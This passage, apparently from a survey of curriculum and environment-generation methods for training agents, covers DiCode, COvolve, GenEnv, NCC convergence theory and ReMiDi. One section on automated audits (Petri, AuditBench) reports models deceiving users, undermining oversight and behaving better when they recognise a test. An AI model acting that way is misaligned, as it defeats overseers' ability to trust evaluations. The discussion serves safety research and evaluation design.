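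The developers' knowledge of teaching also contributed. They prompted the model to make one main change at a time and listed adjusting the help given to the student, such as ready-made workstations, as one option. They nevertheless describe the model as spontaneously removing this help once the student had mastered a level.

DiCode also requires a lot of computation. A run took about 32 hours, compared with 9 for the agent without a curriculum, and the language model needed four additional graphics processors. Recompiling the simulator for new code took nearly half of the 32 hours. The comparison gave each method the same number of game steps, so it doesn't show which would do best with the same amount of computation.

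### COvolve: writing the policies as well

DiCode's student is a neural network, whereas in COvolve, GPT-5.2 writes both the levels and the policies as Python programs. The method keeps every policy and level it accepts, and repeats four steps.

1. GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of an earlier policy. COvolve tries them on the newest level and keeps the best.
2. COvolve runs each stored policy on each stored level for 100 episodes and records the success rates.
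3. It calculates the mixture of policies that does best on its own worst level.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several altered versions of the newest level, and COvolve keeps the one on which this mixture does worst.

If $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of policy $i$ on level $j$, and the agent uses policy $i$ with probability $p_i$, step 3 finds

$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p}\; \min_{j}\; \sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}.$$

The mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate is the policy side of a Nash equilibrium in a game where one player picks a policy and the other picks a level. Suppose an old policy solves level A 90% of the time and level B 20% of the time, while the newest policy solves A 30% of the time and B 80%. Using only the newest policy gives a worst-case success rate of 30%, and using each policy half the time raises it to 50%. The best mixture uses the old policy in 5 episodes out of 12 and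 succeeds 55% of the time on both levels.

The mixture guards against forgetting because an old policy keeps some probability as long as it is still needed for an old level. However, the agent draws its policy at the start of an episode without looking at the level. If it could recognise the level and choose the right policy, it would succeed 90% of the time on A and 80% on B. COvolve therefore preserves specialists, as POET does, without combining their skills into one policy.

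Sygkounas and colleagues tested the method in mazes with locked doors, in a flat space full of obstacles, and in the driving simulator CARLA. The mazes began as empty grids and ended with several doors that the agent had to unlock in the right order. In the driving task, GPT-5.2 added drivers who braked abruptly or ran red lights.

The researchers compared the equilibrium mixture with the latest policy alone and with an equal mixture of all policies. As the collection of levels grew, the latest policy often did worse on earlier levels, while the equilibrium mixture maintained its performance. The table shows success rates in environments outside the collection, averaged over two runs.

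| Test | Latest policy | Equal mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six connected rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Key and door | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Driving in a second town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

The three maze tests were much easier than the generated mazes, and the latest policy already solved all of them, so they don't show any benefit from the equilibrium. The driving result favours the equilibrium, but a nine-point lead across two runs is weak evidence when each method's results varied by several points between runs. The equal mixture did poorly, which shows that keeping old policies isn't enough on its own.

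When GPT-5.2 wrote a policy directly for the hardest level, the policy failed in every domain, which suggests that the intermediate levels helped GPT-5.2 improve its programs. Standard reinforcement-learning agents also did very poorly on the harder mazes. But the COvolve policies could see the whole maze and used A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, so we can learn little from their success about how to train an agent that sees only a small patch of the maze.

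### GenEnv: rewarding the generator for half-solved tasks

DiCode and COvolve change the prompts they give the language model but don't train it. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains the generator as well as the student. Both start as Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The generator, which the paper calls a simulator, writes tasks such as requests that the student must answer by calling the right software tool with the right inputs. Each task comes with a reference answer or a program that checks the student's answer.

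The student attempts a batch of $n$ related tasks. If it succeeds on $k$ of them, its estimated success rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$, and the generator receives the reward

$$R = \exp\left(-\beta\,(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls away from 50%. Since $p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - (p - \tfrac12)^2$, this ranks tasks in exactly the same order as learnability. The generator then trains to imitate its own higher-scoring tasks, and the student trains to answer correctly. GenEnv also leaves out of the generator's training any batch with a success rate below 40% or above 60%. Much of the selection therefore happens before the reward formula has any effect.

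Guo and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes reliable as the number of attempts grows. If one type of task has a true distance $\Delta_1$ from a 50% success rate and another has a larger distance $\Delta_2$, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is at most

$$4\exp\left(-\tfrac{2}{9}(\Delta_2-\Delta_1)^2\,n\right).$$

If the student solves one type of task 50% of the time and another 90% of the time, this limit falls below 1 only after about 39 attempts at each type. The real error rate may be much lower, but the theorem guarantees nothing for small batches.

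The student's success rate on generated tasks began at 14%, then rose and stayed mostly between 40% and 60%. The generator therefore matched task difficulty to the student. The table compares the trained student with the original model and with a model ten times its size on five outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original, 7B | GenEnv, 7B | Qwen 2.5, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 14.2 | 54.5 | 63.5 |
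| BFCL (calling functions) | 7.0 | 41.8 | 35.3 |
| API-Bank (using software tools) | 61.6 | 79.1 | 54.9 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions) | 68.0 | 76.0 | 69.6 |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 14.3 | 16.6 | 20.5 |
| Average | 33.0 | 53.6 | 48.8 |

The headline gain of 40.3 percentage points is on ALFWorld. It overstates what the student can do by itself, because the researchers split each household task into single steps and scored the steps separately. An agent that chooses the right action in 54.5% of steps would probably complete far fewer than 54.5% of tasks, since one early mistake can ruin the rest of the task. The larger model also had no special training for these benchmarks.

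GenEnv also beat three other 7B agents trained for search and tool use, whose averages ranged from 22.3 to 34.7. More useful comparisons kept the same student and changed only the source of its tasks. On BFCL, GenEnv did 12.3% better than a version whose generator kept writing new tasks but received no training. It reached a validation score of 0.458, compared with 0.438 for a student trained on 3.3 times as much synthetic data written in advance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. These results favour matching tasks to the student, but the second gap is small and comes from one benchmark.

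### Audits in which one model tests another

Although a program can check whether an agent reached a goal or called the right function, it can't easily check whether a language model deceived a user. A tester who wrote every conversation by hand would also cover few situations. AI companies have therefore begun to use language models both to create tests and to judge the results.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool for testing language models in simulated environments. A researcher writes a short seed instruction stating what to test, for example whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer. One language model, the auditor, then plays the users and simulates the tools, inventing emails, files and the results of commands as the conversation proceeds. The model under test, called the target, responds as it would to a real user. A third model, the judge, scores the finished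 transcript.

The target's weights don't change, so the audit tests the target rather than training it. The auditor acts throughout the episode, like an adversary that pushes a robot at every step. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, so the audit searches for bad behaviour instead of sampling behaviour at random.

Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. The audits produced cases of deception, whistleblowing, cooperation with harmful requests and attempts to undermine oversight. Every model showed some problem, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025). Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work.

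The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on separate qualities, such as cooperation with misuse or unprompted attempts at self-preservation, so researchers can read the worst transcripts first. In *AuditBench* (2026), an experiment on models with deliberately hidden behaviours, the auditor ran 106 seed instructions three times each. For each model, the researchers kept the 50 transcripts, out of about 318, with the highest combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour.

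Like MADRID's catalogue of football mistakes, such a selection shows that a failure can happen but not how often. Anthropic's later tool Bloom is designed to measure frequency by generating many scenarios for one chosen behaviour. The measured rate still depends on which scenarios the generating model tends to write. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's success in drawing out a behaviour can depend on the context the auditor receives.

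The target may also recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it would in real use. Some researchers give the auditor outside material to make its scenarios more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) instead examines using more computation on each scenario and running the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use. If the scenarios remain unrealistic, finding no bad behaviour is weak evidence of safety, and any bad behaviour found may partly reflect a situation that would never occur.

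Petri has no direct equivalent of regret, because the judge scores what the target did and not how much better it could have done. Running other models on the same seed instruction gives a rough comparison, similar to MADRID's use of reference policies. But the auditor adapts to each target, so two models may end up in quite different situations.

### Broken tasks and faulty rewards

About 60% of the programs that DiCode's language model writes pass the test run. DiCode generates 12 programs whenever it needs 10 and fills any remaining places with old levels. Its developers tried having the model repair broken code but found that the extra working levels weren't worth the computation.

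A level's code can run even when the level is impossible to solve. DiCode has no separate check for this and relies on the student's success rate. An impossible level has a learnability of zero, so DiCode soon stops replaying it and never uses it as a parent. The student still trains on it first, because new levels make up about half of the training whenever DiCode introduces them.

COvolve can't rely on success rates in this way, because its generator minimises them and an impossible level would always score best. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore supply functions that the language model must use and may not change. In the maze, these search for a route to the goal and check that the agent can reach the keys it needs. In the obstacle task, a similar check accounts for the agent's width. In the driving task, the model is prompted to leave at least one feasible way to drive, but proving that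 a car can avoid a crash is much harder than finding a path through a maze.

Errors in the reward are harder to detect. DiCode and COvolve reduce the risk of such errors by restricting what the language model may write. In DiCode, a goal must be a combination of achievements that the game already tracks. In COvolve's obstacle task, code outside the generated environment decides whether the agent has reached the goal.

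Even when a goal is correct, the student can ignore it if other behavior brings more reward. DiCode's students got easy rewards for eating and collecting resources, and ignored the goals the model had set. Their low success rates made these levels look too hard, which would have skewed the model's design of the next ones. DiCode now ends the level when the student reaches the goal and gives a bonus of at least twice the student's average return in the full game. It also gives no reward for achievements that the starting equipment already covers.

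GenEnv gives its generator more freedom, because the generator may write the reference answers. It counts an attempt as usable if only the student's output has the right form and the scoring runs without errors. Suppose a task asks for the cheapest flight, two flights tie for the lowest price, and the reference answer lists only one of them. A student that picks between the two at random succeeds half the time, which earns the generator the highest possible reward. Rewarding learnability filters out mistakes that make the student always succeed or always fail, but it favours mistakes that leave the result to chance. GenEnv's gains on outside benchmarks show that such tasks didn't ruin its training, but they don't show how common those tasks were.

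*Dreaming in Code* suggests also measuring how quickly the success rate changes. A task whose success rate stays at 50% however long the student practises would then lose priority. Measuring the change wouldn't help with a wrong answer that the student can learn to reproduce, so some tasks still need a person or an independent program to check the answers.

### Narrow variety and shared blind spots

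A language model can write endless tasks that differ only in names and numbers. DiCode's rule for choosing parents encourages variety among lines of levels. COvolve, however, always alters its most recent level, and Sygkounas and colleagues list stronger diversity checks as future work. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, conclude that researchers have good methods for checking whether generated environments work correctly, but have done too little to measure their diversity, complexity and realism.

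The novelty measures from Enhanced POET and CENIE do not need a list of parameters, so a developer could apply them to levels written as code, provided the agents can play every level. Both measures would treat two tasks as similar if they differed only in wording and the agents behaved the same way in each.

The auditor, the target and the judge in an audit may also share training data or even come from the same company. If all three treat a misleading answer as acceptable, the auditor may not test for it, the target may give it, and the judge may pass it. More audits with the same models won't reveal this kind of error.

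One partial safeguard is to control what the judge sees. In an experiment on how well models describe their own behaviour, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) has the judge score the transcript before seeing the target's account of itself or the auditor's plans. A second judge then uses this extra material to check the target's account. This order prevents the auditor's expectations from influencing the first score. But both judges are Claude Opus 4.5 and the auditor is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it does little about blind spots that these models share.

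*AuditBench* is a stronger test of the auditing process because its developers know which hidden behaviour was planted in each target and can count how often an audit finds it. A high detection rate would still be evidence mainly about similar behaviours. For targets without planted behaviours, the best available check is for people to read transcripts, including some that the judge scored as harmless.

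### Guarantees without a fixed level space

A minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest regret over a particular set of levels. That set could in principle consist of programs, but nobody can describe all the programs that a language model might write, and the set changes with the model and its prompt. A researcher therefore can't search it for the level with the highest regret or know what share of it a test has covered. Regret is also hard to calculate on a newly invented level, because the best achievable return is usually unknown.

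COvolve's equilibrium gives a guarantee only for the levels it has already stored. If the measured success rates are accurate, no other mixture of the stored policies has a higher worst-case success rate on those levels. The guarantee doesn't extend to the next level, which COvolve chooses because the equilibrium mixture does badly on it.

Results also become hard to compare when each run creates its own levels, as in COvolve. Averaging the runs would combine scores from different tests, so Sygkounas and colleagues show one run in their main results and a second separately. The usual solution is to test every method on levels that no generator in the comparison wrote, such as DiCode's 1,024 ordinary game worlds. This is fair, but it measures average performance on one chosen distribution rather than the worst case over everything the generator could produce.

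A developer can instead keep a fixed list of parameters and have the language model choose their values. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a puzzle in which several agents must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. For each of eight grid sizes, the model being trained sets three numbers: the share of training puzzles of that size, the share of tiles that are holes, and the share of puzzles in which an agent has to wait for another. An ordinary program then builds 4,000 puzzles from these settings. After each round of training, the model receives a summary of its failures and chooses the settings for the next round.

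The researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on puzzles with two agents and tested it on puzzles with three, four or five agents. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions.

| Training | Three agents | Four agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Random settings | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Settings chosen by the model | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

The model's choices helped, but most of the improvement over the untrained model came simply from training on the puzzles. The table also doesn't show whether a simple rule, such as favouring puzzles solved half the time, would have done as well. For the theory, the main advantage is that the program supplies the cost of the best solution to each puzzle, so a researcher could calculate how far the model falls short of it and look for the settings where the shortfall is largest. The drawback is that this generator can never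 add a locked door, which is the kind of limitation language models were supposed to remove.

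## Does training reach the equilibrium the guarantees assume?

The theorems for PAIRED and robust PLR guarantee a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, but neither proof shows that it will. Mead and colleagues still state the guarantee with this condition in 2026. Training can also fail long before equilibrium, as in the racing game where Mediratta and colleagues found that the protagonist never caught up with the antagonist.

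Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* why neural networks are unlikely to reach the equilibrium that the guarantees assume. They also propose a method, NCC, and prove a weaker form of convergence for it.

### From a table of payoffs to neural networks

Dennis and colleagues analyse the game as a table of payoffs, with a row for each deterministic policy and a column for each level. Each player assigns probabilities to its options, and the expected regret is a weighted average of the entries. It therefore changes in a straight line as a player shifts probability from one option to another. Because a straight line is both convex and concave, the regret is convex in the student's probabilities and concave in the generator's. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies, so an equilibrium exists and it doesn't matter which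 player commits first.

In practice, each player adjusts the weights of a neural network. If one network turns left at a junction and another turns right, averaging their weights doesn't produce a network that turns each way half the time, and the averaged network may walk into the wall. Regret is therefore neither convex in the student's weights nor concave in the generator's, so the minimax theorem no longer applies.

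Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) show in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that such a game may have no equilibrium. In their example, one player chooses $x$ to minimize $\sin(x+y)$, and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. Whatever the other player has chosen, the first can bring the value to −1 and the second can bring it to 1, so at least one of them always has a reason to move again. Letting the players choose at random would restore an equilibrium, but an ordinary training run keeps one set of weights per network, not a distribution over many sets.

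A minimax regret policy may still exist in such a game, because its definition only requires the student to commit first and the generator to reply. Jin and colleagues prove that a solution of this kind exists under mild conditions, but finding one is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case.

Training can also circle an equilibrium without converging to it. Suppose the goal is at the end of either a left or a right corridor, and the student has time to try only one. If the student favours the left, the generator moves the goal to the right. The student then learns to go right, and the generator moves the goal back. In a convex-concave game, the average of the players' choices over time can still approach the equilibrium, but averaging a network's weights doesn't average its behaviour. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) note in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for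 Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that, in general, training both players with equal step sizes can cycle or diverge.

PLR has a further problem because it chooses which levels to replay by the rank of their scores. In the earlier three-level example, the scores alone gave the top level a replay probability of 89% and the second 9%. If the two levels' scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can swap these probabilities. Monette (2025) warns in *On Unsupervised Environment Design* that such rules may prevent the generator from converging.

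### Replacing the generator with a list of probabilities

NCC, short for nonconvex-concave optimisation, keeps the student's neural network but simplifies the generator. It starts with a fixed set of $N$ levels, and the generator is just a list of probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_N$, one for each level. The two players compete over

$$\min_x \max_y\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, s(\pi_x, \theta_i) + \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \log y_i .$$

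Here $x$ stands for the student's weights, $\pi_x$ for its policy and $s$ for the score, which is the true regret in the main case. The entropy $H$ is highest when all levels are equally likely, and $\alpha$ sets how much the entropy counts.

Without the entropy term, the generator would put all its probability on the highest-scoring level. In the corridor example, if the student goes left 51% of the time, the generator's best reply is to put the goal on the right every time. If that falls to 49%, the best reply switches completely to the left. With the entropy term, the best reply is

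$$y_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on level $i$. At $\alpha = 0.032$, the value used with regret in the maze, the generator puts the goal on the right 65% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second. A small change in the student now causes only a moderate change in the generator.

The entropy makes the generator's objective strongly concave, meaning it curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so has a single peak. The proof relies on this curvature. The entropy also keeps some variety in the training levels.

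Training repeats these steps.

1. NCC draws a batch of training levels from the generator's probabilities, which start out equal.
2. The student plays every level in the set, and NCC calculates all the scores.
3. The student's weights take a small step towards a higher return on the training batch.
4. The generator's probabilities take a larger step towards the high-scoring levels, and NCC adjusts them so that they still add up to one.

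The generator needs the larger step because the student should learn to handle the mixture of levels on which it performs worst. The generator can keep its probabilities close to the best reply if the student changes slowly, but a student that changes too fast trains on a mixture chosen for an earlier version of itself.

### What the proof guarantees

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the highest value the generator can reach against a student with weights $x$. Building on a theorem by Lin and colleagues, Monette and colleagues prove that for any tolerance $\epsilon$, NCC finds weights at which

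$$\lVert \nabla \Phi(x) \rVert < \epsilon .$$

These weights and the generator's best reply form an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can improve much by taking a small step along its gradient.

This is much weaker than minimax regret, which would require the policy to beat every other policy, not just its close neighbours. Monette and colleagues describe the result as a locally optimal policy, but the gradient can also be near zero at a very bad policy. In a pass-or-fail task, as the earlier analysis of learnability showed, the gradient nearly vanishes when the student almost never succeeds. A student that stands still in almost every episode could therefore meet the theorem's condition while failing nearly every solvable level. Lin and colleagues point out that finding the lowest point of $\Phi$ remains NP-hard in general.

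The entropy term also changes what the student minimises. Suppose there are 4,000 levels, $\alpha = 0.032$, and every level but one has the same regret. The remaining level gets 0.6% of the probability if its regret is 0.1 higher, 11% if it is 0.2 higher, and 75% if it is 0.3 higher, so a student could spend little time on its worst level. Even if training minimised $\Phi$, the student's largest regret could exceed the lowest achievable value by up to $\alpha \log N$, here about 0.27. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this error but raises the proof's limit on training time.

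That limit is of the order of

$$\ell^3\left(\frac{\Delta}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2} + \frac{2}{\alpha\epsilon^4}\right)$$

steps, where $\Delta$ measures how far the initial student is from the best one and $\ell$ limits how sharply the gradient can change. Suppose episodes last 250 steps, returns are at most 1, every action has a probability of at least 1%, and the two constants for the network's smoothness equal 1. The formula for $\ell$ then gives about 20 million, and $\ell^3$ is about $10^{22}$. Limits like this are often very pessimistic, but this one gives a developer no reason to expect convergence within a real training run.

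The theorem also applies to the best set of weights reached during the run. Training could reach suitable weights and then move away from them, and Monette and colleagues leave convergence of the final weights to future work.

The convergence proof also holds if the generator minimises the student's return instead of maximising its regret, so convergence alone is not a reason to prefer regret. If the fixed set contains impossible levels, a return-minimising version could converge while giving them most of the probability.

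A tester can measure a finished agent's largest regret without a convergence theorem if the set of levels is small enough to run the agent on every one and the best return on each is known. This shows how badly the agent does on those levels, but not whether another policy would have a smaller largest regret.

### Which conditions the experiments drop

The proof requires a finite, fixed set of levels, episodes of bounded length and bounded rewards. Each level's probability must stay above a minimum, because the entropy gradient grows without bound as a probability approaches zero. Each action's probability must also stay above a minimum, and the policy must change smoothly with the network's weights. A network with smooth activation functions meets this last condition if its weights stay bounded.

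The score must also make the game zero-sum. True regret does this because the best achievable return on a level is fixed, so raising the student's return by 0.1 lowers its regret by 0.1.

The next table compares these requirements with the practical version of NCC, which performed better.

| Part of the method | In the proof | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Fixed set | New levels can replace low-scoring ones |
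| Score | True regret or negative return | Also learnability or positive value loss |
| Student's training | One plain gradient step per batch | PPO, sometimes with several updates per batch |
| Step sizes | Set by the proof's constants | An adaptive optimiser adjusts them |
| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | Above zero | Zero in one of three environments |

Replacing levels changes $\Phi$ during training, so the student no longer has a fixed function to minimise. In XLand-Minigrid, each round of NCC has 8,192 new candidate levels for a set of 4,000, so one round could in principle replace the whole set.

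XLand-Minigrid is also the experiment with an entropy weight of zero, which removes the strong concavity. Lin and colleagues have a separate theorem for games that are only concave, but halving the tolerance multiplies the main term of its limit on training time by 256 instead of 16. That theorem wouldn't cover this experiment anyway, because the set of levels changes.

On the project page for *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, the researchers call the practical method "not even provably convergent". The paper's theorem covers only the theoretical version of NCC, although *PACE* describes the work as analysing convergence across different methods. PAIRED, PLR and Sampling for Learnability (SFL) still have no convergence proof.

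### Learnability without a pass mark

Rutherford and colleagues suggested using the variance of returns instead of $p(1-p)$ in tasks that don't end in success or failure. The two are equal when success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Monette and colleagues tried the variance but found that, in several environments, returns also varied a lot on levels where the student did very badly.

They therefore multiply the standard deviation of a level's returns, $\sigma_\theta$, by a bell curve that favours levels of middling difficulty:

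$$s(\pi_x,\theta) = \sigma_\theta \cdot \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta \mid \mu, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the student's average return on the level, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of these averages over all stored levels. Suppose $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. The student's returns average 0.5 on level A, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.1 on level B, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation alone would favour B, but the bell curve is only 14% as high at B's average as at A's, so A's score is about five times B's.

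What counts as a "middling" score depends on the other stored levels. If the student averages 0.9 across them, the bell curve favours levels where the student already scores about 0.9. In a pass-or-fail task, the formula doesn't reduce exactly to $p(1-p)$, because it uses the standard deviation and the bell curve.

The convergence proof requires a zero-sum game, so it doesn't cover a teacher that maximizes learnability in either form. If a student's success rate on a level rises from 20% to 50%, the student's return improves and the level's learnability also rises, from 0.16 to 0.25, so both players gain. Above 50%, further improvement by the student lowers learnability, and the players' interests conflict again.

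### Results in three environments

Monette and colleagues trained ten students per method and report improvements over earlier methods in two of the three environments.

In mazes with 60 blocks, NCC solved more of the test levels than the earlier methods. When it used true regret to score levels, it also did far better than every other method on the worst solvable levels. Of the three environments, the researchers could calculate true regret only in the maze. Giving PLR the true regret didn't improve its results, so better information alone probably doesn't explain NCC's lead. The theoretical version remained competitive here, which is the most direct evidence that the method covered by the proof can train a useful student.

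The largest improvement came in XLand-Minigrid, but only with learnability as the score. This version also had a changing set of levels, so its success is weak evidence about the proof.

In the survival game Craftax, NCC with the generalised learnability score beat PLR, the strongest earlier method there. But SFL did about as well with the same score, so the new score seems to matter more in Craftax than how NCC trains its generator.

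NCC also has to play every stored level in each round. The table gives the average training time in minutes.

| Method | Maze | XLand-Minigrid | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCC with learnability | 63 | 212 | 335 |
| SFL | 28 | 557 | 269 |
| PLR | 45 | 168 | 205 |
| Domain randomization | 43 | 162 | 208 |

The maze times are only roughly comparable, because NCC ran on different hardware from the other methods. Monette warns that playing the whole set every round may be infeasible in slower simulators.

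### When the student stops learning

Proofs of convergence also assume that the student can keep improving. To test this, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026, *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*) trained students with PLR for 2 billion steps on Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks in three sizes.

The students' weights kept growing, especially in the largest tasks. In those tasks, the students also became worse at predicting which situations would lead to higher returns, and their networks' representations became less varied. PLR continued to prioritize levels with low learnability that the students rarely solved.

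Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed only the student's training, keeping the same rules for choosing levels and the same number of steps. They clipped the student's weights to a fixed range and had it predict probabilities for different ranges of return instead of a single number. Together, these changes raised the average success rate and return across PLR, SFL and ACCEL in all three task sizes. In the largest tasks, clipping alone did about as well as both changes together. These results are good evidence that the student's training was limiting these methods, though they don't show that weight growth was the direct cause.

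Clipping is also one way to meet NCC's condition on the size of the weights, so developers may find that condition easy to meet. But clipping doesn't meet the other conditions, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim that their students reach a minimax regret policy.

A training curve that levels off is therefore weak evidence of an equilibrium. A developer could check by freezing the generator's distribution and training a new student on it. If the new student earns a higher average return, the old one wasn't playing its best response, so the game had not reached an equilibrium. If it does no better, the problem may be the objective itself. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that learning can also stall when the generator picks only levels whose regret the student can't reduce further.

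## What minimax regret leaves unlearned

A student that reaches equilibrium has the lowest possible worst-case regret, but it can still perform badly on most levels or greatly overestimate how often rare events happen. Both problems arise when the student can't observe something about the level that affects what it should do.

### Two mazes that look the same

Beukman and colleagues give the example of a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with the goal on one side, but the student can't see which. The student earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a wrong turn. The level space contains a T-maze with the goal on the left, another with the goal on the right, and many ordinary mazes, where the student earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

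If the student turns left with probability $q$, its expected return is $2q - 1$ when the goal is on the left and $1 - 2q$ when it is on the right. The best achievable return is 1 in both cases, so the regrets are $2(1-q)$ and $2q$. The larger regret is smallest at $q = 0.5$, where both are 1. The table shows this for three students.

| Student | Regret, goal left | Regret, goal right | Regret, ordinary mazes | Largest regret |
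|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at random, solves ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turns at random, stands still in ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Always turns left, solves ordinary mazes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Minimax regret ranks the first two students equally, although the second is useless in every ordinary maze. At least one T-maze always has a regret of 1 or more, and no ordinary maze has more than 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret chooses only T-mazes. A student that already turns at random has nothing left to learn there, so training is unlikely to produce the first student. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

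Minimax regret provably selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if the rewards meet certain conditions and a single policy can solve every solvable level. No policy can reliably solve both T-mazes, so the example doesn't contradict this theorem. Mead and colleagues mention only the conditions on the rewards when they restate the guarantee.

Stagnation can also be partial. If the T-maze rewards were 0.5 and −0.5, the student could not reduce its maximum regret below 0.5. The generator would choose ordinary mazes until the student's regret on them fell to 0.5, which happens when it solves about 44% of them. Further improvement on those mazes would not lower its maximum regret.

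*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* gives stagnation as one reason to score levels by something other than regret, and describes learnability as the main alternative. Learnability solves the T-maze problem only if the student happens to settle on one direction. If the student always turns left, learnability is zero in both T-mazes, so the generator moves on to other levels. But if the student turns at random, both T-mazes get the maximum score, as in the earlier example with two doors.

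### Refining the game in stages

Beukman and colleagues keep the minimax regret guarantee and add rounds of training to improve the student elsewhere. Each round is a new game between the student and the generator, with two restrictions.

- The generator may not choose any level that an earlier generator chose at equilibrium.
- The student must act as before whenever its observations and actions so far could have occurred on one of those earlier levels. In all other situations, it may change its behaviour.

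In the example, the first round produces a student that turns at random in T-mazes. In the second round, the generator can choose only ordinary mazes. The student learns to solve them while its behaviour at the T-junction stays fixed. The rounds continue until the generator has chosen every level. Beukman and colleagues call the resulting policy Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret.

Let $\pi_i$ be the student's policy after round $i$, and $\Theta'_i$ the set of levels that generators chose in earlier rounds. If every round reaches equilibrium, the refinement theorem guarantees three things.

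1. Every $\pi_i$ is still a minimax regret policy over all levels.
2. The largest regret on the levels not yet chosen never rises:

$$\max_{\theta \notin \Theta'_i} \text{Regret}(\pi_i, \theta) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \notin \Theta'_i} \text{Regret}(\pi_{i-1}, \theta).$$

3. The regret on levels chosen in earlier rounds stays the same.

The second guarantee holds because the student could always keep its old policy. Its regret on the remaining levels may still be higher than the lowest that any policy could achieve there. Suppose an ordinary maze begins with a junction that looks exactly like the one in the T-mazes, but the goal is always on the left. The student has to turn at random there too, because it can't yet tell the mazes apart.

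The word "Bayesian" refers to a property proved in a second theorem. In every situation the final policy can reach, it acts as if it had some belief about which level it was in, updated that belief correctly from its observations, and chose the best action given that belief.

Beukman and colleagues show that requiring minimax regret afresh in every situation can ruin the overall guarantee. In their example, the student receives a signal about which of two levels it is in, then bets 100 dollars on one of them. The signal is right 99% of the time. If the student follows it, it wins 98 dollars on average in either level, for a regret of 2. If it instead applies minimax regret after seeing the signal, it disregards the signal's accuracy and treats both levels as possible. It then bets at random, and its regret rises to 100. The refined game avoids this by changing behaviour only in situations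 that earlier rounds could not produce.

### ReMiDi

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, turns this definition into an algorithm. The theoretical version trains a separate policy for each round and combines them. The practical version trains one network and builds on robust PLR, which trains the student only on stored levels with high regret.

1. ReMiDi runs robust PLR with one level buffer for a fixed number of iterations, 1,000 in the maze.
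2. It freezes this buffer and starts an empty one.
3. When the student plays a new level, ReMiDi repeats the student's actions on every level in the frozen buffers and compares the observations.
4. If the observations match those from a stored level throughout the episode, ReMiDi rejects the new level. Otherwise, the level can enter the new buffer if its regret is high enough.
5. During training, ReMiDi updates the student only on the parts of an episode that differ from everything in the frozen buffers.
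6. After another fixed number of iterations, it returns to step 2, until it reaches a set number of buffers.

A filter for duplicate levels can't replace step 4, because the T-mazes in the maze experiment all had different surrounding walls but gave the student the same observations.

Step 5 only approximates the rule that earlier behaviour must stay fixed. The student uses the same network weights in every situation, so an update for ordinary mazes can still change how it acts in a T-maze. Beukman and colleagues suggest occasionally returning to the old buffers to prevent this, but didn't do so in their experiments.

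### Experiments with unavoidable regret

Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with robust PLR. They gave both methods the true regret or a close substitute so that poor estimates wouldn't distort the comparison. In the maze experiment, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. PLR trained almost entirely on these and did poorly on human-designed test mazes. ReMiDi trained on T-mazes at first, then switched to ordinary mazes, and solved more test mazes.

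In a second maze experiment, the generator could blindfold the student by replacing its observations with zeros. Although PLR trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels, its students solved many test mazes without the blindfold. ReMiDi did better, but stagnation evidently did less harm here, presumably because some of what a student learns blindfolded is useful when it can see.

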